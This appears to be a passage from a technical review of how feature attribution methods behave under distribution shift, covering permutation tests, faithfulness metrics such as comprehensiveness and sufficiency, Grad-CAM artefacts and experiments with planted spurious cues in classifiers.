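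The attributions changed because the forest received different inputs, not because of errors in KernelSHAP. With three bands of equal width, the forest received an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same attributions if one rounds the ages of the person and the reference rows and leaves the model unchanged. If one robot records weight to the gram and another to the nearest 100 grams, the engineer should round both sets of readings the same way before comparing attributions.

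With LIME, the change exceeded the rerun noise in only two of the six cases, partly because LIME's attributions varied more between reruns. This variation can mask a change that would be detectable with a more stable method.

### Testing a shift against ordinary variation

Suppose the touch classifier also uses friction, vibration and sound, with coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The engineer has 60 familiar objects that were not in the training data, and 20 new ones. To test whether the attributions have shifted, the engineer can proceed as follows:

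1. Choose a distance before examining the new objects, such as the absolute difference between average attributions. Encode all the data the same way, and combine features that duplicate each other.
2. Split the familiar objects at random into groups of 40 and 20, keeping all recordings of an object together. Compute the distance for each feature, using one reference sample for both groups.
3. Repeat this 999 times with new splits, random seeds and reference samples. This gives the distribution of distances without a change of domain.
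4. Compute the distance between 40 familiar objects and the 20 new ones in the same way.
5. Count the repeats $b$ with a distance at least as large, and calculate the p-value as $(b+1)/1000$.
6. Correct for testing several features. Holm's method, which Patel also uses, multiplies the smallest of five p-values by 5, the next by 4, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it.

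The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Feature | 95th percentile of familiar distances | Distance to new objects | Repeats at least as large | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.61 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Heat | 1.07 | 1.38 | 11 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Vibration | 0.27 | 0.28 | 39 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Friction | 0.54 | 0.45 | 99 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
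| Sound | 0.16 | 0.04 | 599 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the attributions for weight and heat have shifted. Vibration would also have passed without the correction, but with five uncorrected tests, there is a considerable chance that at least one will pass by luck. With only 19 repeats, no p-value could be below 0.05, so no feature could pass after the correction.

The engineer can start with a few dozen combinations of seed and reference sample instead of running the attribution program 999 times, because new splits can reuse the stored attributions. *RoSHAP* (2026) models how attributions vary over data splits, seeds and retrained models. Under mild conditions, its aggregated attributions are approximately normal in large samples, so the engineer can estimate their distribution with much less computation.

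Retraining adds no noise if the engineer compares familiar and new objects with one fixed classifier. But if the attributions for familiar objects came from an earlier version of the classifier, the ordinary variation must also include distances between the attributions of retrained versions. To find out whether the training data tend to produce a classifier with this shift, the engineer should repeat the test on, say, ten retrained classifiers. If the shift appears in nine of them, it is not a quirk of one training run.

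The groups in step 2 are the same sizes as those in the real comparison because averages over fewer objects vary more. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on matches from Europe's top leagues and applied them to a Taiwanese university team. They found less stable explanations for the university matches and suggest that university football has a less settled structure. But they had only 17 university matches, and a sample that small could produce some of the instability by itself.

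The test also depends on what the familiar objects cover. If all 60 came from one kitchen, objects from almost any other kitchen might produce a significant shift. For a robot that moves every month, the useful baseline is the variation between its previous kitchens. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi used past changes as a baseline in this way, but for a simpler list of effects on average yield. They forecast a similarity of 0.831 for 2024 from earlier years, with an 80% range of 0.755 to 0.942, and fixed the forecast before the final analysis. The actual similarity was 0.811, which is within that range, so the change was ordinary for one year to the next.

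## Whether attributions stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs

Even an attribution shift that clearly exceeds the ordinary variation may come from the attribution method rather than the classifier. Suppose the method explains the touch classifier accurately for familiar objects but exaggerates the role of weight for new ones. The engineer would then see a shift towards weight even if the classifier relied on weight no more than before. To rule this out, the engineer has to check whether the attributions for the new objects are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the classifier used.

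Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large neural network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They remove the features an attribution ranks highest, which should change the prediction if the attribution is faithful. Most of the evidence on how these tests behave in new domains comes from text classifiers, whose features are words or pieces of words.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

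Let $R$ be the words with the highest attributions, for example the top 10%, and let $p(\hat y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class $\hat y$ for the text $x$. The two usual measures are

$$\mathrm{Comp} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when one deletes the top words, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency, in this form, is the drop when one keeps only the top words, so a lower value is better.

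An explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a film review contains the words "great" and "superb", and either is enough for the classifier to call it positive. An explanation that selects only "great" has perfect sufficiency because that word alone preserves the prediction. Its comprehensiveness is zero because removing "great" leaves "superb", which also preserves the prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

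Another test, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients pass it by construction, so a pass in a new domain would not be evidence that the attributions are accurate there.

### Texts with missing words

Deleting words produces texts unlike any in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Hiding the word leaves only a blank marker, which never occurred in training. The classifier still gives the marker some probability of being positive, but that probability depends on its random initial weights and other settings, not on anything it learned.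 Every attribution for this classifier compares a word's probability with that arbitrary one.

Sara Hooker and colleagues had earlier objected that when features are replaced, one can't tell whether the prediction changed because important information is missing or because the input has become strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model the cause is clear, since replacing the features was the only change. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while these explanations depend partly on accidents of training, as do sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

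One remedy is to also train the classifier on incomplete texts, by adding a copy of each training text that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the classifiers much less sensitive to missing words.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed this into a full test. During training, they hide a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch. To test an attribution method, they hide the top 10% of words, recompute the attributions, hide the next 10%, and so on. They recompute because "superb" may become important only once "great" is hidden. They also check statistically whether the incomplete texts produce familiar activations in the network's inner layers. On 16 datasets, attributions from methods that work by hiding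 words became consistently more faithful after this training.

Both remedies require control over training, so they don't help an engineer who receives a finished classifier. They also make only the gaps familiar, so if a classifier trained on film reviews is applied to guitar reviews, the remaining words are still new to it.

### Random attributions as a yardstick

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, were the first to measure the faithfulness of feature attributions in new domains. They trained BERT sentiment classifiers on six review datasets, then tested five attribution methods on each classifier, using reviews from its own domain and two others. In many cases faithfulness scores rose in the new domains, although the researchers had expected them to fall along with accuracy.

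Their scores are normalized versions of the two measures. Let $d(z) = \max(0,\, p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid z))$ be the drop in probability when $z$ replaces the full text, and let $\varnothing$ be a text with every word blanked out. Their formulas then reduce to

$$\mathrm{NormComp} = \frac{d(x \setminus R)}{d(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{d(R)}{d(\varnothing)}.$$

High values are now good for both. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged the scores over four sizes of $R$, from 2% to 50% of the words.

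The table shows comprehensiveness scores for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift attributes a prediction by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input. Scaled attention takes the weights BERT uses to combine words and multiplies them by their gradients. The random scores come from assigning importance to words at random. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

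| Test reviews | F1 | Random | DeepLift | DeepLift's lead | Scaled attention | Scaled attention's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Film reviews, full length | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift's lead over random attributions was 0.04 on both Yelp and film reviews. Its own faithfulness score improved on film reviews, but so did the score of random attributions, by the same amount. Random attributions can't have become more faithful, so the improvement isn't evidence that DeepLift did. Only scaled attention increased its lead over random attributions, and only on full-length film reviews.

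Random comprehensiveness rose in ten of the study's twelve changes of domain, and random sufficiency fell in eight. The normalization may be partly responsible. Suppose the classifier gives a familiar review a probability of 0.95 and a blank text 0.50. If deleting a few words lowers the review's probability by 0.05, the comprehensiveness is 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. If the classifier is less sure of an unfamiliar review and gives it 0.75, the same drop makes the comprehensiveness 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The score nearly doubles although deleting the words had the same effect. Sufficiency falls for the same reason.

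Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method in a new domain only if it beats random attributions there. DeepLift and plain attention weights failed this test when a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews was applied to grocery reviews. Their comprehensiveness was 0.25 and 0.22, respectively, compared with 0.27 for random attributions.

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained BERT on older texts and tested eight attribution methods on texts from the same period and two later ones. They divided each method's result by the result for random attributions, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. On Yelp reviews, scaled attention scored above 2.16 on both measures in every period. LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP generally failed to beat random attributions. In three datasets,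 the classifier's accuracy fell steadily over time, but for most methods sufficiency, one of the two measures, did not fall with it. A loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanations have become worse.

Dividing a method's score by the random score can lead to a different conclusion than subtracting the random score from it. For the Yelp classifier, DeepLift's comprehensiveness is 1.33 times the random score in its training domain and about 1.2 times in the new domains. By the ratio, DeepLift became slightly less faithful, although rounding in the published figures could explain the decline.

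The random baseline also helps in judging methods meant to make explanations more faithful. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, retrained classifiers on the same six datasets to resist small disturbances and to rely on words with large attributions. On reviews of musical instruments, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but that of random attributions rose almost as much, from 0.16 to 0.52. This suggests that the retrained classifier is mostly better at handling any incomplete text. The improvement for DeepLift was more convincing, because its lead over random attributions grew from 0.05 to 0.30.

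A fair baseline has to delete as many words as the explanation does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that select single words with ones that select whole phrases, and hides the same number of words for each of them and for the random baseline. Hase and colleagues set a harder standard with random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the one with the best score. With equal computing budgets, LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently beat random search on their six datasets. Only their own search method did, and like random search, it optimises the score directly.

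### A fraud detector over time

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* compared explanations from earlier and retrained models as part of a wider study of faithfulness over time. The model is an isolation forest, which is an anomaly detector rather than a classifier, and it is trained without fraud labels. It splits the data at random points and gives high scores to card payments that it can separate from the rest with few splits. The attribution method follows a payment through the splits and gives a feature more credit the more sharply its splits shrink the group containing that payment.

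The study trained the detector on the earliest 60% of the payments and split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 payments each. The general form of the explanations hardly changed across these windows. The five largest attributions made up 18% of the total in the first window and 17% in the last, and the rankings in neighbouring windows correlated at 0.81 to 0.83.

To measure faithfulness, the study replaced the top-ranked features with their median values from the training period and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score. Replacing the single top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. With 20 features the ratio fell to 12.2, because a random set of 20 is more likely to include some that matter.

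Replacing the top five features changed the original detector's score by 3.49% in the first window and 3.17% in the last. The study concludes that drift made the explanations less faithful, but its results for other detectors cast doubt on this. The score of a detector trained only on the last window also changed more in the first window (3.06%) than in the last (2.89%). Unfamiliar data can't explain that decline, so the later payments must differ in some other way. The attributions had also become slightly more spread out. If the top five features account for less of the score, replacing them should change it less, even when the attributions are perfectly faithful.

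The finding that old explanations remain partly useful for retrained detectors is better supported. The old explanations' top features had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features, and 72% to 77% of the effect of the new explanations' top features. By these figures, the new explanations were 30% to 39% more effective, although the study reports 25% to 30%.

The study attributes all this to covariate shift, because two tests found no concept shift. In the first, a random forest trained on fraud labels did not perform significantly worse in any later window. In the second, a classifier distinguished training payments from later ones with an accuracy of about 0.68 to 0.70, with or without the fraud labels as an input. This second test is weak, because only 3% to 4% of the payments were fraudulent. Even if the labels had allowed the classifier to assign every fraudulent payment to the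 correct period, its accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point.

Meanwhile, the anomaly detector became much worse at finding fraud. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between catching fraud and raising false alarms, fell by 46%. Fraud also became rarer, dropping from 4.32% to 3.75% of payments, but that change is too small to explain the whole decline. These results are consistent with the first test, because an isolation forest finds fraud only if it looks unusual. It can miss fraudulent payments that look more like legitimate ones, even if a forest trained on labels still recognises them. But the decline is so large, and the second test so weak, that concept shift remains possible.

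### Grad-CAM and pixels a network cannot use

Attribution errors are easiest to prove when part of the input has no effect on the output. Grad-CAM can highlight such parts because it averages the gradients over each feature map before multiplying them by the activations.

Suppose a network has one filter and a grid of two cells, one for the top half of the picture and one for the bottom, and its score is twice the top activation. The gradients are 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so Grad-CAM gives the filter their average, 1, as its weight. If the activations are 3 at the top and 5 at the bottom, the Grad-CAM map is also 3 and 5. The map is brighter at the bottom, even though the bottom half doesn't affect the score.

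This can shift the attributions without changing what the network uses. Suppose someone photographs the same jug on a patterned tablecloth, and the bottom activation rises from 5 to 10. The score is still 6, but the bottom's share of the map rises from 63% to 77%. An engineer would probably conclude that the network had begun to rely on the tablecloth.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that this is more than a contrived case. They consider a network with one layer of $V$ filters, a pooling step and a linear output layer. All weights are random with standard deviation $\tau$, except that the weights connecting the bottom half of the grid to the output are zero. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell, including those in the bottom half, satisfies

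$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert .$$

Here $hw$ and $h'w'$ are the numbers of cells before and after pooling, and $\lVert m \rVert$ measures the brightness of the image patch corresponding to the cell. With random weights, the weighted sum of activations at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive sums, so the average is positive wherever the picture is not black.

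The proof covers only untrained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained one on ImageNet. They permanently cut the connections from the lower part of the last grid, so the bottom 24% of each picture could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. They then made 200 test pictures with one animal in the part that could affect the output and another of the same kind in the part that could not. Half were composites of two photographs, and an image generator produced the rest.

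They measured a map's strength as the square root of its summed squares, then divided the strength in the invisible strip by that of the whole map. A uniformly bright map would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22%, and six of the seven other methods also highlighted the strip. The exception was HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell and scored zero. In the two-cell example, it gives 6 and 0. But HiResCAM can also miss areas that the network uses. Its maps were blank over 61% of the picture, although the network could use more than half of that area because its filters carry information from one cell to its neighbours.

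Averaging the gradients loses nothing in the last grid of networks such as ResNet50. These networks average each filter's grid before the output layer, so every cell in a filter's grid has the same gradient. On other types of network, engineers can compare the Grad-CAM map with one from HiResCAM, which doesn't average gradients. If only the Grad-CAM map shifts in a new domain, the averaging is the likely cause.

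### Explainers designed for changing data

*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) presented PRoFILE, an early attempt to make the attribution method itself more reliable. PRoFILE trains a second network alongside the classifier to predict the classifier's loss on each input. A feature's importance is how much the predicted loss rises when that feature is masked, so the method needs no labels for new data. It gave more faithful attributions than earlier methods on data with changed correlations, corrupted photographs and digits from another collection. Its main weakness is that the predicted loss would have to be accurate even on inputs where the classifier is confidently wrong.

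A more radical approach is to avoid artificial inputs altogether. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose DFAX, which uses only real data and the classifier's predictions for them. For feature $s$ of an input $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$, the attribution is

$$I_s(x) = p_s(x_s \mid \hat y) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes}),$$

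where $p_s$ is a smooth estimate of how common each value of the feature is. A value gets a large attribution if it is common among inputs that the classifier puts in the predicted class and rare among the others.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images. They measured the average probability of the predicted class while replacing features in order of importance, so a low value is good. DFAX averaged 0.32, compared with 0.52 for SHAP and 0.57 for random attributions. In the reverse test, which restores features one by one, a high value is good. DFAX scored 0.77, while SHAP scored 0.55, slightly below the 0.58 for random attributions. However, the tests replaced features with random numbers, so the scores depend on the kind of artificial input that DFAX avoids.

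DFAX is also poorly suited to finding spurious cues because, like conditional Shapley values, it can credit a feature that the classifier ignores. If a classifier used only heat, but weight separated its predicted classes equally well, DFAX would give both features equally large attributions for the steel flask.

Avoiding artificial inputs doesn't solve the problem of new data either. Li and Ting assume that the input, the reference data and the training data all come from the same distribution, and they did not test a shift. If the robot lifts an anvil ten standard deviations heavier than the average training object, almost no object in either class weighs that much, so DFAX would normally give weight an attribution near zero, even though weight adds 30 to the touch classifier's score.

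*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the explainer to the new data. The method explains the internal representations of language models, not the contributions of input words. Each layer of a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers. A dictionary explainer breaks each list down into a few directions from a large learned collection, the dictionary. Many directions in the dictionary correspond to recognisable concepts. On a new kind of text, the model's numbers may vary along directions that the dictionary covers badly.

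The method needs about 2,000 unlabeled examples of these internal numbers from the new domain. It first rotates the dictionary towards the directions in which the numbers vary most, then adjusts the dictionary to reproduce the numbers more accurately. The part of the explainer that determines which concepts are active stays the same. For GPT-2, an older, very small language model, the whole process took half a second.

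Lim and colleagues measured comprehensiveness by removing the 32 strongest internal features. For GPT-2 with one type of dictionary, adaptation raised the score from 1.03 to 1.62 on financial filings and from 0.74 to 0.96 on prompts designed to provoke false statements. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B with another type of dictionary, adaptation raised the score on such prompts only from 0.789 to 0.794.

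They explain the loss of faithfulness by the distance between the directions the dictionary covers and those the model uses on the new text. They prove that the dictionary reproduces the model's activations less accurately as this distance grows. But when they applied only the rotation to GPT-2, the distance fell to zero and comprehensiveness also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44. The adjustment alone raised comprehensiveness to 0.85 while leaving most of the distance in place. An explainer can therefore cover the directions used on new data and still be less accurate in identifying what the model relies on.

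## Tests with planted spurious cues

Nobody can simply read off which cues a large network has learned, but researchers can teach it one on purpose. Suppose the engineer adds a faint hum to every training recording of a metal object. The hum has nothing to do with metal, so a classifier that relies on it has learned a spurious cue, and the engineer knows exactly what that cue is. The test then has four steps:

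1. Train one classifier on the recordings with the hum and another, as a control, on the same recordings without it.
2. Add the hum to new recordings of plastic objects. If the first classifier now answers "metal", it uses the hum. The control's answers should stay the same.
3. Compute attributions for both classifiers, on recordings with and without the hum.
4. Check whether the attributions reveal which classifier uses the hum.

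Step 2 is necessary because a classifier can ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly, in which case a small attribution for the hum would be correct. The control is necessary because a method can give the hum a large attribution just because it is in the recording. If the attribution is large for both classifiers, it does not show that the classifier relies on the hum.

### Birds, dogs and clothes

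Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto pictures of the sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers then compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks all of the background and none of the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and was close to 0 for random ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. With a more lenient ideal, which weights the background by the method's own attributions when the animal is absent, all 15 scored at least 0.78. The researchers concluded that attributions can reveal a spurious background. However, they calibrated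 the scores against a random map rather than maps from a clean network, so part of the similarity might be unrelated to what the network learned.

To test unfamiliar domains, they also computed attribution maps for small pictures of clothes, using one network trained on clothes and three trained on other things. The table shows how closely the maps from those three resembled the maps from the clothing network.

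| Method | Measure | Trained on digits | Trained on birds and dogs | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | SSIM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | Rank correlation of pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | SSIM | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | Rank correlation of pixels | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

A person looking at these maps could easily believe that a network trained only on handwritten digits had learned which features identify a shirt. Part of the resemblance comes from the baseline. Integrated gradients scale with the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so with the usual black baseline, the black area around the shirt gets zero attribution for every network.

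The rank correlations suggest that a statistical comparison might find differences that people miss. But retraining also changes attributions, and the experiment did not include a second clothing network to measure how much retraining alone changes them. The experiment also compared different networks on the same pictures, while the robot's engineer is comparing one classifier's attributions across different objects.

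Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to rate whether a dog breed classifier was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three attribution methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network. Participants also rejected a network applied to breeds it had not been trained on, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

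### When the user does not know the cue

Someone who already suspects the background can easily check it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't suspect a spurious cue. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, they gave one class a spurious cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

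To confirm that a network used cue $c$ to predict class $j$, they added the cue to pictures without it that the network had put in other classes, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The experiment therefore covers networks that rely on a cue very strongly or hardly at all, but not those in between.

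The table shows how closely maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Bone age, spurious | Bone age, normal | Knee, spurious | Knee, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
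| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture.)

The methods marked the tag whether or not the network used it. For dogs, the plain gradient even matched the ideal map better with the normal network than with the one that used the tag. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, had the highest scores for both kinds of network. The 2020 experiments help explain this. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the weights in a network's upper layers, so the maps must depend heavily on the picture itself.

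The attribution methods could not reliably detect the blurred background, even when the researchers knew where to look. Their maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from spurious and normal networks for pictures without the cue. They reasoned that if these maps look alike, someone who sees only such pictures will not notice that a network relies on the cue. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods, which is weak or barely above weak on their scale. The maps from the other methods did differ, but maps from two normal networks with different random starting weights might differ just as much. Someone who has only one network also cannot make this comparison.

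When a planted cue is absent from a picture, the attribution map usually shows little sign of it. Bacha and George planted a patch in the training images of a classifier trained to recognise sheep. When the classifier misclassified a sheep in a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The map could not show the cause of the error because the cause lay in the training images.

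The clearest evidence about users comes from a further study, in which 200 people rated dog breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Half of them were warned that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a spurious network a median rating of 3, with or without the warning, compared with 4 for people who saw only its predictions. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used a concept method, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept chosen by the user.

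### A trained detector in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain useful information that people can't see. They replaced the user with a classifier trained to predict from an explanation whether the network behind it was spurious. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

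For each of three cues, a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole picture, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise shapes in simple computer-generated pictures. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new pictures. The table shows its accuracy with integrated gradients on two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes.

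| Cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the detector was almost perfect even on maps for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to classes the cue had never marked. People would see nothing unusual in those maps. The detector may have been responding to a general difference between networks trained on altered and unaltered data, which would not tell an engineer what the cue is.

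Two other kinds of explanation also did better than guessing. A method that lists influential training examples scored 0.68 to 0.89, and one that extracts concepts scored 0.57 to 0.74.

The two groups asked different questions, as the table shows.

| | Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Cardozo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the explanations | People, and similarity scores | A trained detector |
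| Preparation | None, or a warning about possible cues | Explanations from 140 networks with known answers |
| Pictures | X-rays and photographs of dogs | Generated shapes |
| Least visible cue | Blurred background | Noise over the whole picture |

The reply's main results don't conflict with those of the paper it answers, because a map can contain information that a detector can learn to use after seeing 140 networks but a person with one network can't. The cue was less unknown to the detector than the reply's title suggests, since Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same kind of cue. The scores therefore don't show whether a detector trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes.

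Cardozo and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues disagree about similarity scores. Cardozo and colleagues created artificial maps, some marking exactly the right region and others containing only noise. On the test for a known cue, the ideal maps scored 1.00, but the noise scored 0.97. Adebayo and colleagues had reported scores near zero for random images. The two groups may have scaled their maps differently, which can strongly affect SSIM. A similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without scores for random maps and maps from clean networks, all processed the same way.

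### Conspicuous features

The false alarms on hospital tags raise the question of whether attribution methods mark features because the network uses them or because they stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a pale, translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the class. The third training set had no watermarks.

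They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The table shows this ratio for integrated gradients on pictures of dogs, along with each network's AUC on three kinds of test data.

| Watermarks in training | AUC, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | AUC, half of each marked | AUC, none marked | Ratio, marked pictures | Ratio, unmarked pictures |
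|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 | 2.31 | 1.20 |

Only the networks trained with watermarks mostly on dogs had learned the spurious cue, as their AUCs fell sharply when the watermark stopped predicting the class. Yet their attributions barely differed from those of the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class. Across five attribution methods, this difference in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the ratio, while the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, gave a ratio of 1.58 on watermarked dogs and 1.05 on unmarked ones.

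The networks trained without watermarks had the highest ratio. If one of them were moved to a domain with watermarks, its ratio would roughly double, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that it had learned the watermark as a cue in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mostly on how conspicuous a feature is and little on the model. But the networks trained without watermarks had lower AUCs when half the pictures had one, and lower still when most of the marked pictures were dogs. The watermark apparently pushed their scores towards "cat", so part of the attribution may have correctly reflected a response to the watermark, even though the networks had not learned that response from the labels.

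The same explanation doesn't apply to networks trained with watermarks on half of each class, because their AUC hardly depended on the watermark. These networks may have used the watermark's pixels to correct for the parts of the animal it covered. The ratio also ignores signs, so positive and negative contributions within the watermark both increase it, even if they cancel out in the score.

The choice of baseline mattered too. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low numbers, the networks performed about as well as before, but integrated gradients now gave watermarked areas less attribution than unmarked ones in the two groups trained with watermarks. This is probably mostly because a bright watermark is far from a baseline of zero under the usual code and close to it under the reversed one. A different baseline might reduce the problem, but the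 experiment used only default settings and one type of small convolutional network.

They found a similar pattern with brightness, a cue that has no location. They darkened half the pictures of animals and brightened half the pictures of vehicles in the training data. The resulting networks had an AUC of 0.968 on similar pictures but 0.643 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five attribution methods gave more weight to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changed brightness only in networks trained on pictures in which brightness predicted the class.

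*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trains a second classifier to predict a sensitive attribute and checks whether both classifiers rank image regions in a similar order. This doesn't require marked cue regions, but someone has to choose the attribute. Conspicuous regions could complicate the comparison, since both classifiers might rank the same region first simply because it stands out.

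### Atypical splits between image and text

Some classifiers take both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and its report. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents Counterfactual Modality Attribution, a method for finding predictions that depend on an unusual mix of the two.

The method first searches for small edits to the image and text that change the classifier's answer. This edited pair replaces the usual reference. Let $v(S)$ be the log odds of the original answer when the parts in $S$ are original and the rest are edited. With $I$ for the image and $T$ for the text, the attributions are

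$$\Phi_I = v(\{I\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(\{T\}) - v(\varnothing),$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(\{I,T\}) - v(\{I\}) - v(\{T\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The last term is the part of the joint effect that the sum of the separate effects doesn't account for. The method compares these three numbers with those of a reference population and flags an input if its distance from the 25th most similar reference input is unusually large.

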